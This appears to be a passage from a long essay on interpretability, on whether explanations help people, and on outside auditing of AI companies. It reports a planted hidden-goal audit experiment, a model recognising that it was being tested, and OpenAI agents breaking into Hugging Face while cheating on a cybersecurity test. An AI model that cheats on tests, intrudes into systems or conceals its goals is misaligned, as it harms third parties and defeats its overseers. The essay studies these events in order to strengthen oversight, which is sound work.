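Joshi and colleagues think counterfactual claims are still largely unverifiable without controlled data. This seems too pessimistic for a single prompt, since anyone with the weights can rerun the prompt with the network's activity altered. The difficulty is getting from one prompt to a general claim about what a feature means.

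Interventions can also help researchers choose between rival circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal case, which a lender's network can illustrate. Let X be 1 if an applicant lives in a district with many defaults and 0 if she doesn't. Units A and B both copy X, and the network refuses her if either unit is on. A researcher wants to know whether the circuit responsible for refusals is A alone, B alone, or both.

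The paper scores an explanation *e* by its average error over a set of tests:

L(e) = average of D(what the network does, what *e* predicts).

Here D is 0 if the two agree and 1 if they differ. If the researcher tries only the two possible values of X, all three circuits have an error of 0. Preferring the simplest explanation would make things worse, because it would rule out the correct answer, A and B together, and leave A alone tied with B alone.

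Now suppose the researcher also tests both values of X with A forced on, and again with B forced on, for six tests in all. When X is 0 and A is forced on, the network refuses the applicant, but the circuit with B alone predicts that it will accept her. The circuit with A alone makes the same mistake when X is 0 and B is forced on. Each has an error of 1/6, and only the circuit with both units has an error of 0. An engineer who accepted the circuit with A alone, and removed A to stop the network from using districts, would find that it still refused the same people.

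The example is easy because the researcher knows which units to switch on. In a large network, finding an intervention that separates the rival explanations may be the hardest part, and the XOR placements conflicted even though they had all passed an interventional test. More tests can shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly, but they may never reduce it to one. Joshi and colleagues want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. Claiming that the circuit is one of three candidates is less exciting than naming a single circuit, but it is more likely to be true.

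They also accept that what people can discover about a model depends on how they interact with it. They compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. Here they concede a good deal to the humanistic view, since a researcher without the right tool would never see the difference, but the difference exists before anyone tests for it.

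### What the network settles and what people choose

Williams and colleagues defend a position between the two views. Biologists can describe a neuron's firing as a single step or explain it by the channels that open and close in the cell's membrane, and neither level is the only real one. Williams and colleagues think researchers should likewise judge a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps them understand, predict and change what the network does. Researchers may need different divisions for different purposes.

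This works well for features that split and for the three-part clock, but it does not work for the XOR results, because Méloux and colleagues deliberately held the question and the type of answer fixed. Their explanations are rival descriptions of the same steps at the same level. They suggest that people who only want to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation, and point out that classical mechanics has long had two formulations that posit different entities but make the same predictions.

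The scientific view is easiest to defend as a claim about interventions. If someone switches off unit A in the lender's network, the effect is a fact about the network and does not depend on who switches it off. The stronger claim is that each behaviour has one true explanation, which a good method will recover. Evidence went against this claim in the networks where researchers could check every candidate explanation. It may hold up better in networks trained on harder tasks, but nobody has shown that.

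The humanistic view is right about much of what interpreters add to an explanation. They decide which behaviour to explain, how finely to divide it, which features to group together and what to call them, and a different choice could be just as careful. But the view is wrong if it treats the network's behaviour as equally open to interpretation. Looking at a feature in a different context cannot make "Michael Jordan" an accurate label for it if the feature responds more strongly to "synergy".

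People can sometimes get what they need without settling on one explanation. All three circuits in the lender's network imply that an applicant from a district with many defaults would have got the loan if she had lived elsewhere. If she wants to challenge the refusal, that matters much more to her than whether the network used unit A, unit B or both.

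## Do explanations help the people who receive them?

An explanation is useful to someone refused a loan only if it lets her do something she couldn't do before. She might *predict* whether the lender's model would approve a different application, or *contest* the refusal to someone who can reverse it. A loan officer reading the same explanation might *correct* the model where it is wrong. Many lawyers and ethicists who think people are owed explanations assume that explanations make these things possible.

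An explanation might also just make the applicant feel informed or trust the lender more. A letter saying that an advanced model weighed 40 facts about her, and gave the most weight to her savings, could satisfy her without telling her how much she needs to save. Experiments therefore have to measure what people can do with an explanation separately from how they feel about it.

### Spotting a readable model's mistakes

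*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear formula. Some could see the formula and its weights, while others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two facts about each apartment (floor area and number of bathrooms) or eight. Everyone saw the same apartments and, almost always, the same predictions, so differences in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the formula.

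In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised estimating the prices of ten apartments and learned the true price of each. For twelve more apartments, most of them guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate, while a comparison group had no model. People who could see the two-fact formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But they followed it no more closely than other people followed the hidden eight-fact formula, even though copying the model would have improved their estimates of ordinary apartments.

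The last apartment was chosen to produce an inflated price. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the formula added $350,000 per bathroom, so the two extra bathrooms added $700,000. People who could see the formula had the information they needed to notice the problem, but on average their estimates stayed closer to the inflated price than those of people who couldn't see the formula.

A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the American average, had the same result. In the third, 1,000 people estimated every price before they saw the model at all. The researchers then measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction m, from a first estimate u₁ to a final one u₂:

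weight of advice = |u₂ − u₁| / |m − u₁|.

Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway toward the prediction, giving it a weight of 0.5. People gave no more weight to predictions from a visible formula that used two facts than to those from a hidden formula that used eight. This time, seeing a formula did not make them worse at correcting its mistakes.

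The researchers suspected that the numbers had distracted people from the odd apartment in the earlier experiments. They tested this on 800 more people by warning some of them that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. As before, people who saw the formula corrected its estimate less if they weren't warned. The difference essentially disappeared among those who were.

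These readable models helped people predict the models' outputs but not correct their mistakes. The result may not apply to the defendant who checks Rudin's short list of rules against her own record, because she already knows how many offences she has committed. The participants had to notice something strange about an apartment they had never seen.

### Better decisions or more agreement

Earlier studies often found that explanations made people's decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, 2020) noticed that the models in these studies were much better at the task than the people. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the model alone 87.0%, and people with the model's help 74.6%. When the gap is that large, anything that makes people agree with the model more often will raise their scores, whether or not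 they understand the model.

Bansal and colleagues chose tasks on which people and the model were about equally accurate. They recruited 1,626 people online to judge whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or to answer questions from the American law school entrance exam. The model got 84% of the reviews and 65% of the exam questions right. Participants who had the model's help saw its recommendation and its confidence level. Some also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a short written argument for an exam answer.

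On all three tasks, people with the model's help did better than either people or the model alone. Adding explanations did not significantly improve this result. On the beer reviews, accuracy was 89% with the confidence score alone and 88% when the words that most influenced the model were also highlighted.

Explanations made people more likely to accept the model's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, a change that the averages did not show. Out of 50 reviews, the model was right on 42 and wrong on 8. If an explanation persuades someone to accept one more correct recommendation and one more mistaken one, her score stays the same and she is no better at telling the two apart. Accepting a machine's advice when it is wrong is called *over-reliance*. The book reviews were a partial exception, perhaps because people could spot the model's mistakes more easily there.

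Participants often felt that explanations had helped them when they hadn't. On the exam questions, 63% of people found the model useful when it came with expert-written explanations, which argued for two answers whenever the model was unsure, compared with 45% when it came with the confidence score alone. The two groups' exam scores did not differ significantly.

### What the combined studies show

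More recent evidence is mostly consistent with this. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies in which people chose between set answers. It reports results as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how much individual scores typically vary). If the standard deviation is 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of 0.9 points.

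| Comparison | Effect on accuracy (g) |
|---|---|
| AI advice with explanations, against no help | 0.52 |
| AI advice with explanations, against AI advice alone | 0.09 |
| The same, in studies with a low risk of bias | 0.05 (not significant) |
| The same, in studies with a high risk of bias | 0.28 |

Most of the benefit came from the advice, and explanations added very little. They seemed to help most in the studies with the weakest methods. The effect was −0.02 for counterfactual explanations and 0.11 for feature attributions, but the difference between types of explanation was not significant.

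Some individual studies are more encouraging. In *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension of radiology*, people without medical training were more accurate when they saw explanations. *Knowing (not) to know* describes two experiments in which experts could hand tasks over to an AI. Seeing how the AI made its predictions brought the experts' confidence closer to their performance, and they delegated more often. This is useful because people who know their limits can ask for help at the right time. But *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review, found that over-reliance and similar biases sometimes appeared when explanations seemed highly reassuring or clinicians were short of time.

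Whether explanations increase trust is a separate question. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.2 between a system's explainability and people's trust in it, which means explainability accounts for only about 4% of the variation in trust. They also describe a project in Vienna that showed people how an online tool had calculated their carbon footprints. The details made little difference to users, who trusted the tool largely because researchers, not a company, had built it. *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* found that explanations raised trust in some studies but in others slowed people down or demanded more mental effort.

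None of this shows whether the trust was deserved. If a lender mistakenly refuses someone a loan, an explanation that makes her trust the decision harms her.

### When a language model explains itself

The meta-analyses contain little about chatbots. Haag covers attributions, counterfactuals and examples of similar cases, and Atf and Lewis deal mainly with systems that do not generate text. A language model can write its own explanations, which are fluent but not necessarily faithful. Atf and Lewis cite Turpin, who found that the step-by-step reasoning a model writes before its answer may not reflect the real reasons for that answer.

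The exam questions in Bansal and colleagues' experiment are the closest comparison to explanations from a language model. One of the researchers wrote a short argument for every possible answer, including the wrong ones. When the model recommended a wrong answer, people who saw the argument for it did worse than people who saw only the confidence score. A language model can produce an argument like that for almost any answer, so its explanations could well increase over-reliance. The evidence is indirect, however, because a person wrote the arguments and the model was far weaker than current ones.

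Better models will also make this harder to study. If a model is nearly always right, explanations that simply persuade people to agree with it will raise people's scores, as they could in the study of hotel reviews. Researchers will have to look separately at the cases where the model is wrong, which will be rarer.

### From an explanation to a successful appeal

Accuracy on these tasks is also weak evidence of whether explanations help people contest decisions. The participants in Haag's study classified cases the researchers gave them and had no refusal of their own to overturn, so the result for counterfactuals is little evidence against telling applicants what would have changed the outcome. A customer won a ruling against Dun & Bradstreet, and Dutch parents helped to expose the benefits scandal. These cases show that people can succeed, but not how often an explanation leads someone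 to challenge a decision or how often the challenge works.

Counting appeals would not be enough to find out. Suppose a lender refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them by mistake, and a reviewer reverses every mistake that someone appeals. Without explanations, 50 people appeal and 10 of them win. Explanations might then have either of two effects:

- They help people recognise mistakes. Only 30 people appeal, but 20 of them win.
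- They reassure everyone equally. Again 30 people appeal, but only 6 of them win.

The number of appeals falls by the same amount in both cases. The success rate helps only partly, because in the second case it stays at 20% even though four more mistakes go uncorrected. Researchers would need to know which refusals were mistakes, including those that nobody appealed.

Real reviewers will also miss some mistakes. If the reviewer reads the same explanation as the applicant, she may become more likely to agree with the model, as Bansal and colleagues' participants did. The explanation could make an appeal less likely to succeed. Asking reviewers to judge the file before they see the model's score might reduce this risk. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest something similar for people who use models to make decisions.

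### Poor design or the wrong recipient

Supporters of explanations can reply that the experiments gave people little chance to benefit. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 studies in a meta-analysis announced in MIT Sloan's *Humans and AI* (2024). That meta-analysis found that people working with AI often made worse decisions than the better of the two would have made alone. In a typical study, people judged about 30 cases in one session, without practice, and were never told the right answers. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave anyone this feedback.

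People and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone when people received explanations but no feedback (g = −0.31). They seemed to do better when people received both (g = 0.30), but the 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so there may be no benefit. No study directly compared feedback with no feedback, and the studies that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways.

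The comparison also doesn't isolate what the explanations contributed. Bansal and colleagues told people whether they were right after every review, and these people did better than the model alone, but equally well with or without explanations. Such feedback is hard to provide in lending, where nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid, and the applicant may see only one decision.

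Better design can still help, as the warning about unusual apartments did, but making people doubt a recommendation is only useful if they can work out the right answer. When the model was unsure, Bansal and colleagues showed people the reasons for a second answer. People then agreed with the model less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

Explanations may also be going to the wrong people. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed a test case that the model would get wrong by reading its formula and noticing how heavily it weighted bathrooms. Seeing the same weights did not help participants spot the mistake, but the researchers understood the model, had time to study it and were looking for a way to make it fail.

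Orgad and colleagues likewise want researchers to decide who will act on an explanation before designing it. An applicant may see nothing unusual in a letter that says "insufficient savings", but an advocate who compares hundreds of letters might notice that the lender gives this reason far more often to people from one district. This is a good argument for sending explanations to advocates and regulators as well as applicants, though these groups might over-rely on the explanations too.

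*Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation* (2019) showed that a developer can make a discriminatory model's explanations look innocent. An applicant can't detect this from the explanation in her letter, and a regulator might detect it only with access to the training data or the original model.

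## Does developers' knowledge of their models make them answerable to the public?

A regulator who suspects that a company has doctored its explanations needs the model or its training data to check. The companies that built the most powerful models hold both, and they also do most of the research on what happens inside those models. Anthropic could weaken Claude Sonnet 4.5's recognition that it was being tested, but nobody outside the company can repeat that experiment without its permission.

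A company that knows how its model works is better able to give an account of it. But accountability in Bovens's sense also requires that someone else have the power to ask for that account, judge it and impose consequences, and the company's knowledge doesn't give anyone that power.

### An audit of a planted goal

In March 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on auditing a language model for hidden goals. To give the model such a goal, the researchers first trained it on invented documents describing dozens of quirks in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One quirk was a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit some of these quirks. It also exploited others that it had never been rewarded for exploiting, which suggests it had learned a general aim of getting high scores from reward models.

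Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal or how the researchers had trained it. Three teams had the model's weights and training data. They searched the data, tried to provoke odd behaviour and used sparse autoencoders to look for suspicious features, and all three found the goal. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the answers, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

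Like the fourth team, most outside researchers have neither the model's weights nor its training data, so the team's failure is a warning about audits that rely on conversation alone. But the failure doesn't show which of the two the team needed. Also, if one of the four teams was going to fail whatever its access, there was a 1 in 4 chance that it would be this one.

The experiment can't show much about goals that nobody planted. The documents about reward models were in the training data, where a search could find them, but a goal that arises by accident may not be described in any training document. The organisers also knew which goal they had planted, so they could tell which teams had found it. In a real audit nobody has that knowledge, so a team that finds nothing can't be sure the model has no hidden goal.

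### What outsiders can check in a safety report

Companies sometimes publish evidence from a model's internals in its system card, as Anthropic did for Sonnet 4.5. Outside readers can judge whether the controls were sensible and whether the conclusions follow from the published numbers, but they can't rerun the steering experiments, try other directions or see the scenarios Anthropic left out.

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, which argue for a conclusion about how dangerous its models are, and it lets some outsiders see part of the evidence. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the February 2026 report's section on the automation of AI research. It did not think the report adequately supported its conclusion. One problem was a survey of how people inside the company used the model, which METR thought was too small and coarse to reveal much about the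 overall risk.

The public could not have reached that judgement as easily. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including Anthropic's own research tests and internal monitoring. Anthropic had shared some of this evidence with METR, which did not examine whether leaving it out of the report was appropriate. The review shows what an informed critic can add, but the faults it found in the survey were ordinary faults of method that examining the network's internals would not have exposed.

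Access to the models themselves has grown. For a 2025 review, METR received internal documents and written answers from Anthropic and interviewed key employees. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI also gave it access to their most capable internal models and to raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This is more than customers usually see, but a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer.

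### Evaluators inside the companies

Access to records is of limited use to investigators who don't have time to read them. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Two METR employees and a researcher from another nonprofit investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site in total and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

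In September Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said his company would do the same and give evaluators "employee-like access".

Anthropic has gone further towards keeping the promise. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had started work. Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic says it can't veto their findings. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted material. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

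METR may not see the model's architecture, the plan of its layers and connections. This seriously limits any study of the network's mechanisms, since an attribution graph is hard to build without knowing what the parts are. METR could perhaps use tools that Anthropic's researchers have already built, but it would then depend on the company it is auditing.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November and named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. A team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot starting in early December and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. The blogger thezvi quotes many of the other terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good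 Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it assesses | What it may examine | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Internal systems, much as Anthropic's risk assessors do | No model architecture or customer data |
| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one very large training run | Answers from saved versions of the model, and training and monitoring records | Narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
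| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models and saved versions, training data, monitoring systems | Can publish what employees say only if OpenAI confirms it or other evidence establishes it |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their written reasoning, selected tests and past transcripts | Can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
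| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and unwanted behaviour | The internals of models | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

OpenAI says assessors can receive source code and checkpoints (saved copies of a model from different stages of training) when an evaluation needs them. But Goodfire is the only one of its four assessors whose stated job is to analyse what happens inside the models. Goodfire's findings go first to OpenAI, and Goodfire will publish some of them. Its work may well make the models safer, but thezvi reasonably says it looks a lot like contract work.

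Goodfire has other ties to the industry. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* describes it as backed by Anthropic. Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI's approach down, so the episode doesn't show that it would soften its findings. But an independent examiner is still in an awkward position when its client might one day buy it.

### Who sets the questions

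Some experts think auditors need inside knowledge to do a competent audit. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a framework from AVERI, an organisation founded by Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI. AVERI defines four levels of assurance and argues that credible audits depend on deep access. Anthropic adds that a company can't publish everything, because some of the information would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. A sensible answer is to give a few outsiders deep access and let them publish their conclusions.

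The weakness of outside assessment is that the company chooses the assessors and influences what they look for. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for its assessors in September. One principle gives the company time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. This delay is reasonable for a security hole that criminals could use, but much less so for a finding that the company broke its own rules. According to thezvi, none of OpenAI's four assessments checks whether the company follows its own safety practices and commitments.

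OpenAI also limits whom assessors may talk to. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's staff, the staff must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, points out that employees help investigators find their blind spots, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to abandon. Korbak has a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms do let assessors see much less than an employee could.

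OpenAI replies that nobody has yet set standards for such evaluations and that it expects to make the evaluations deeper. It adds that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Transluce has secured a useful protection against narrow terms, since it will publish what it asked to see, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Readers will then know where the evaluation has gaps, though not what the missing information would have shown.

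Money can also influence the questions evaluators ask. Anthropic's first named evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and that the two companies already run a business group together. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. METR and Transluce are better placed in this respect. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs and must approve the participating staff.

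Moller, in *Who Gets to Study AI (And Why That Matters)*, argues that the problem starts earlier, with interpretability research itself. The people with the deepest access often have the most to gain from showing that models can be understood and trusted. Moller thinks researchers therefore often make two arguments when they present a result. The first is that they have found some mechanism. The second is that the model is governable and that they are the ones to trust when they say so.

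Moller's example is a series of papers from Anthropic. The company first showed that hidden behaviours can survive safety training, which made people who can look inside a model seem indispensable. It then presented probes that detect such behaviours. A company trying to deal with a real danger it had found would publish the same papers in the same order, so the order is weak evidence of bias. Moller accepts that the order doesn't disprove the science.

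The worry about selection is harder to answer. Anthropic did publish its inconvenient findings about Sonnet 4.5 recognising tests, but someone who reads five published investigations can't tell whether the company carried out five or fifty. An outside evaluator who could see the full list of investigations and choose some of the questions would be a much better safeguard than the company's candour.

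Evaluators can sometimes keep their questions secret from the company. MINT Research quotes Google DeepMind researchers describing tests in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts. This stops a developer from preparing its model for the test, but the evaluator would still see only the model's answers, like the fourth team in Anthropic's experiment.

### Who judges, and what follows

Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The public will get a version from which OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove confidential information. The Dun & Bradstreet ruling also allows a court or data protection authority to see more than the public does, but the committee oversees OpenAI from within the same organisation. OpenAI calls the committee independent, and it may act on the findings, but it isn't answerable to the people the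 models affect.

Evaluators can impose almost no penalties themselves, but they can publish their findings. Ananny and Crawford noted that publicity works on institutions that are vulnerable to shame. AI companies seem somewhat vulnerable, since both made their September promises after embarrassing incidents. But a company may not invite back an evaluator that criticises it too freely.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, does little to change this because it is voluntary. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. In ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says it committed to independent assessments of its safety controls. A company could keep either promise, as worded, without letting anyone examine a model's internals. The American and British governments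 also test models, but under voluntary agreements, as OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* explains.

Legislation could take these choices away from the companies. Illinois's SB 315 concerns annual audits from 2028, so the public has nothing to read yet. California's AB 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state. Rules about auditors could help with conflicts of interest like Accenture's, but enrolling doesn't give an auditor the right to see a model. An annual audit can likewise consist of reading policies and interviewing managers unless the law specifies what the auditor may examine. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but doesn't make clear what that means in practice.

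Public prosecutors and regulators can impose consequences. California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and ITPro reports that the attorney general claims the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a "loss of control". State attorneys general had also obtained commitments about safety decisions from OpenAI when it restructured, according to Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that doubts whether the company's nonprofit parent has enforced them. A court can order OpenAI to produce records and witnesses, which none of OpenAI's assessors can do. But a lawsuit comes after the harm, and the state's lawyers will need experts who can understand the models.

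Officials with power over the companies currently know much less about the models than the best-informed evaluators, who have little such power. A law could bring this knowledge and power together by giving a regulator the right to appoint evaluators and receive their unredacted reports.

### What open models can and can't replace

Researchers can study a model whose weights are public without anyone's permission. They can test one another's findings, as they have done with attribution graphs, and publish results that embarrass the developer.

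Developers who release only a model's weights leave out the training data, which the successful teams in Anthropic's experiment also had. Ai2, a nonprofit research institute, also publishes the data and methods it uses to refine its models. Goodfire used these to predict how training would change a model's behaviour, trace unwanted behaviour to individual training examples, and test repairs that preserved the improvements training had made. Anyone else can repeat this work, unlike Goodfire's work inside OpenAI.

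This makes open models useful for testing auditing methods and for training people who could later carry out audits. Outsiders with that experience would also be harder to mislead about what access they need. But a fault in one model's training data may not exist in another's. If researchers traced an unwanted behavior to particular examples in Ai2's data, OpenAI's customers would have good reason to ask whether OpenAI's data had the same fault, but only someone with access to that data could check the answer.
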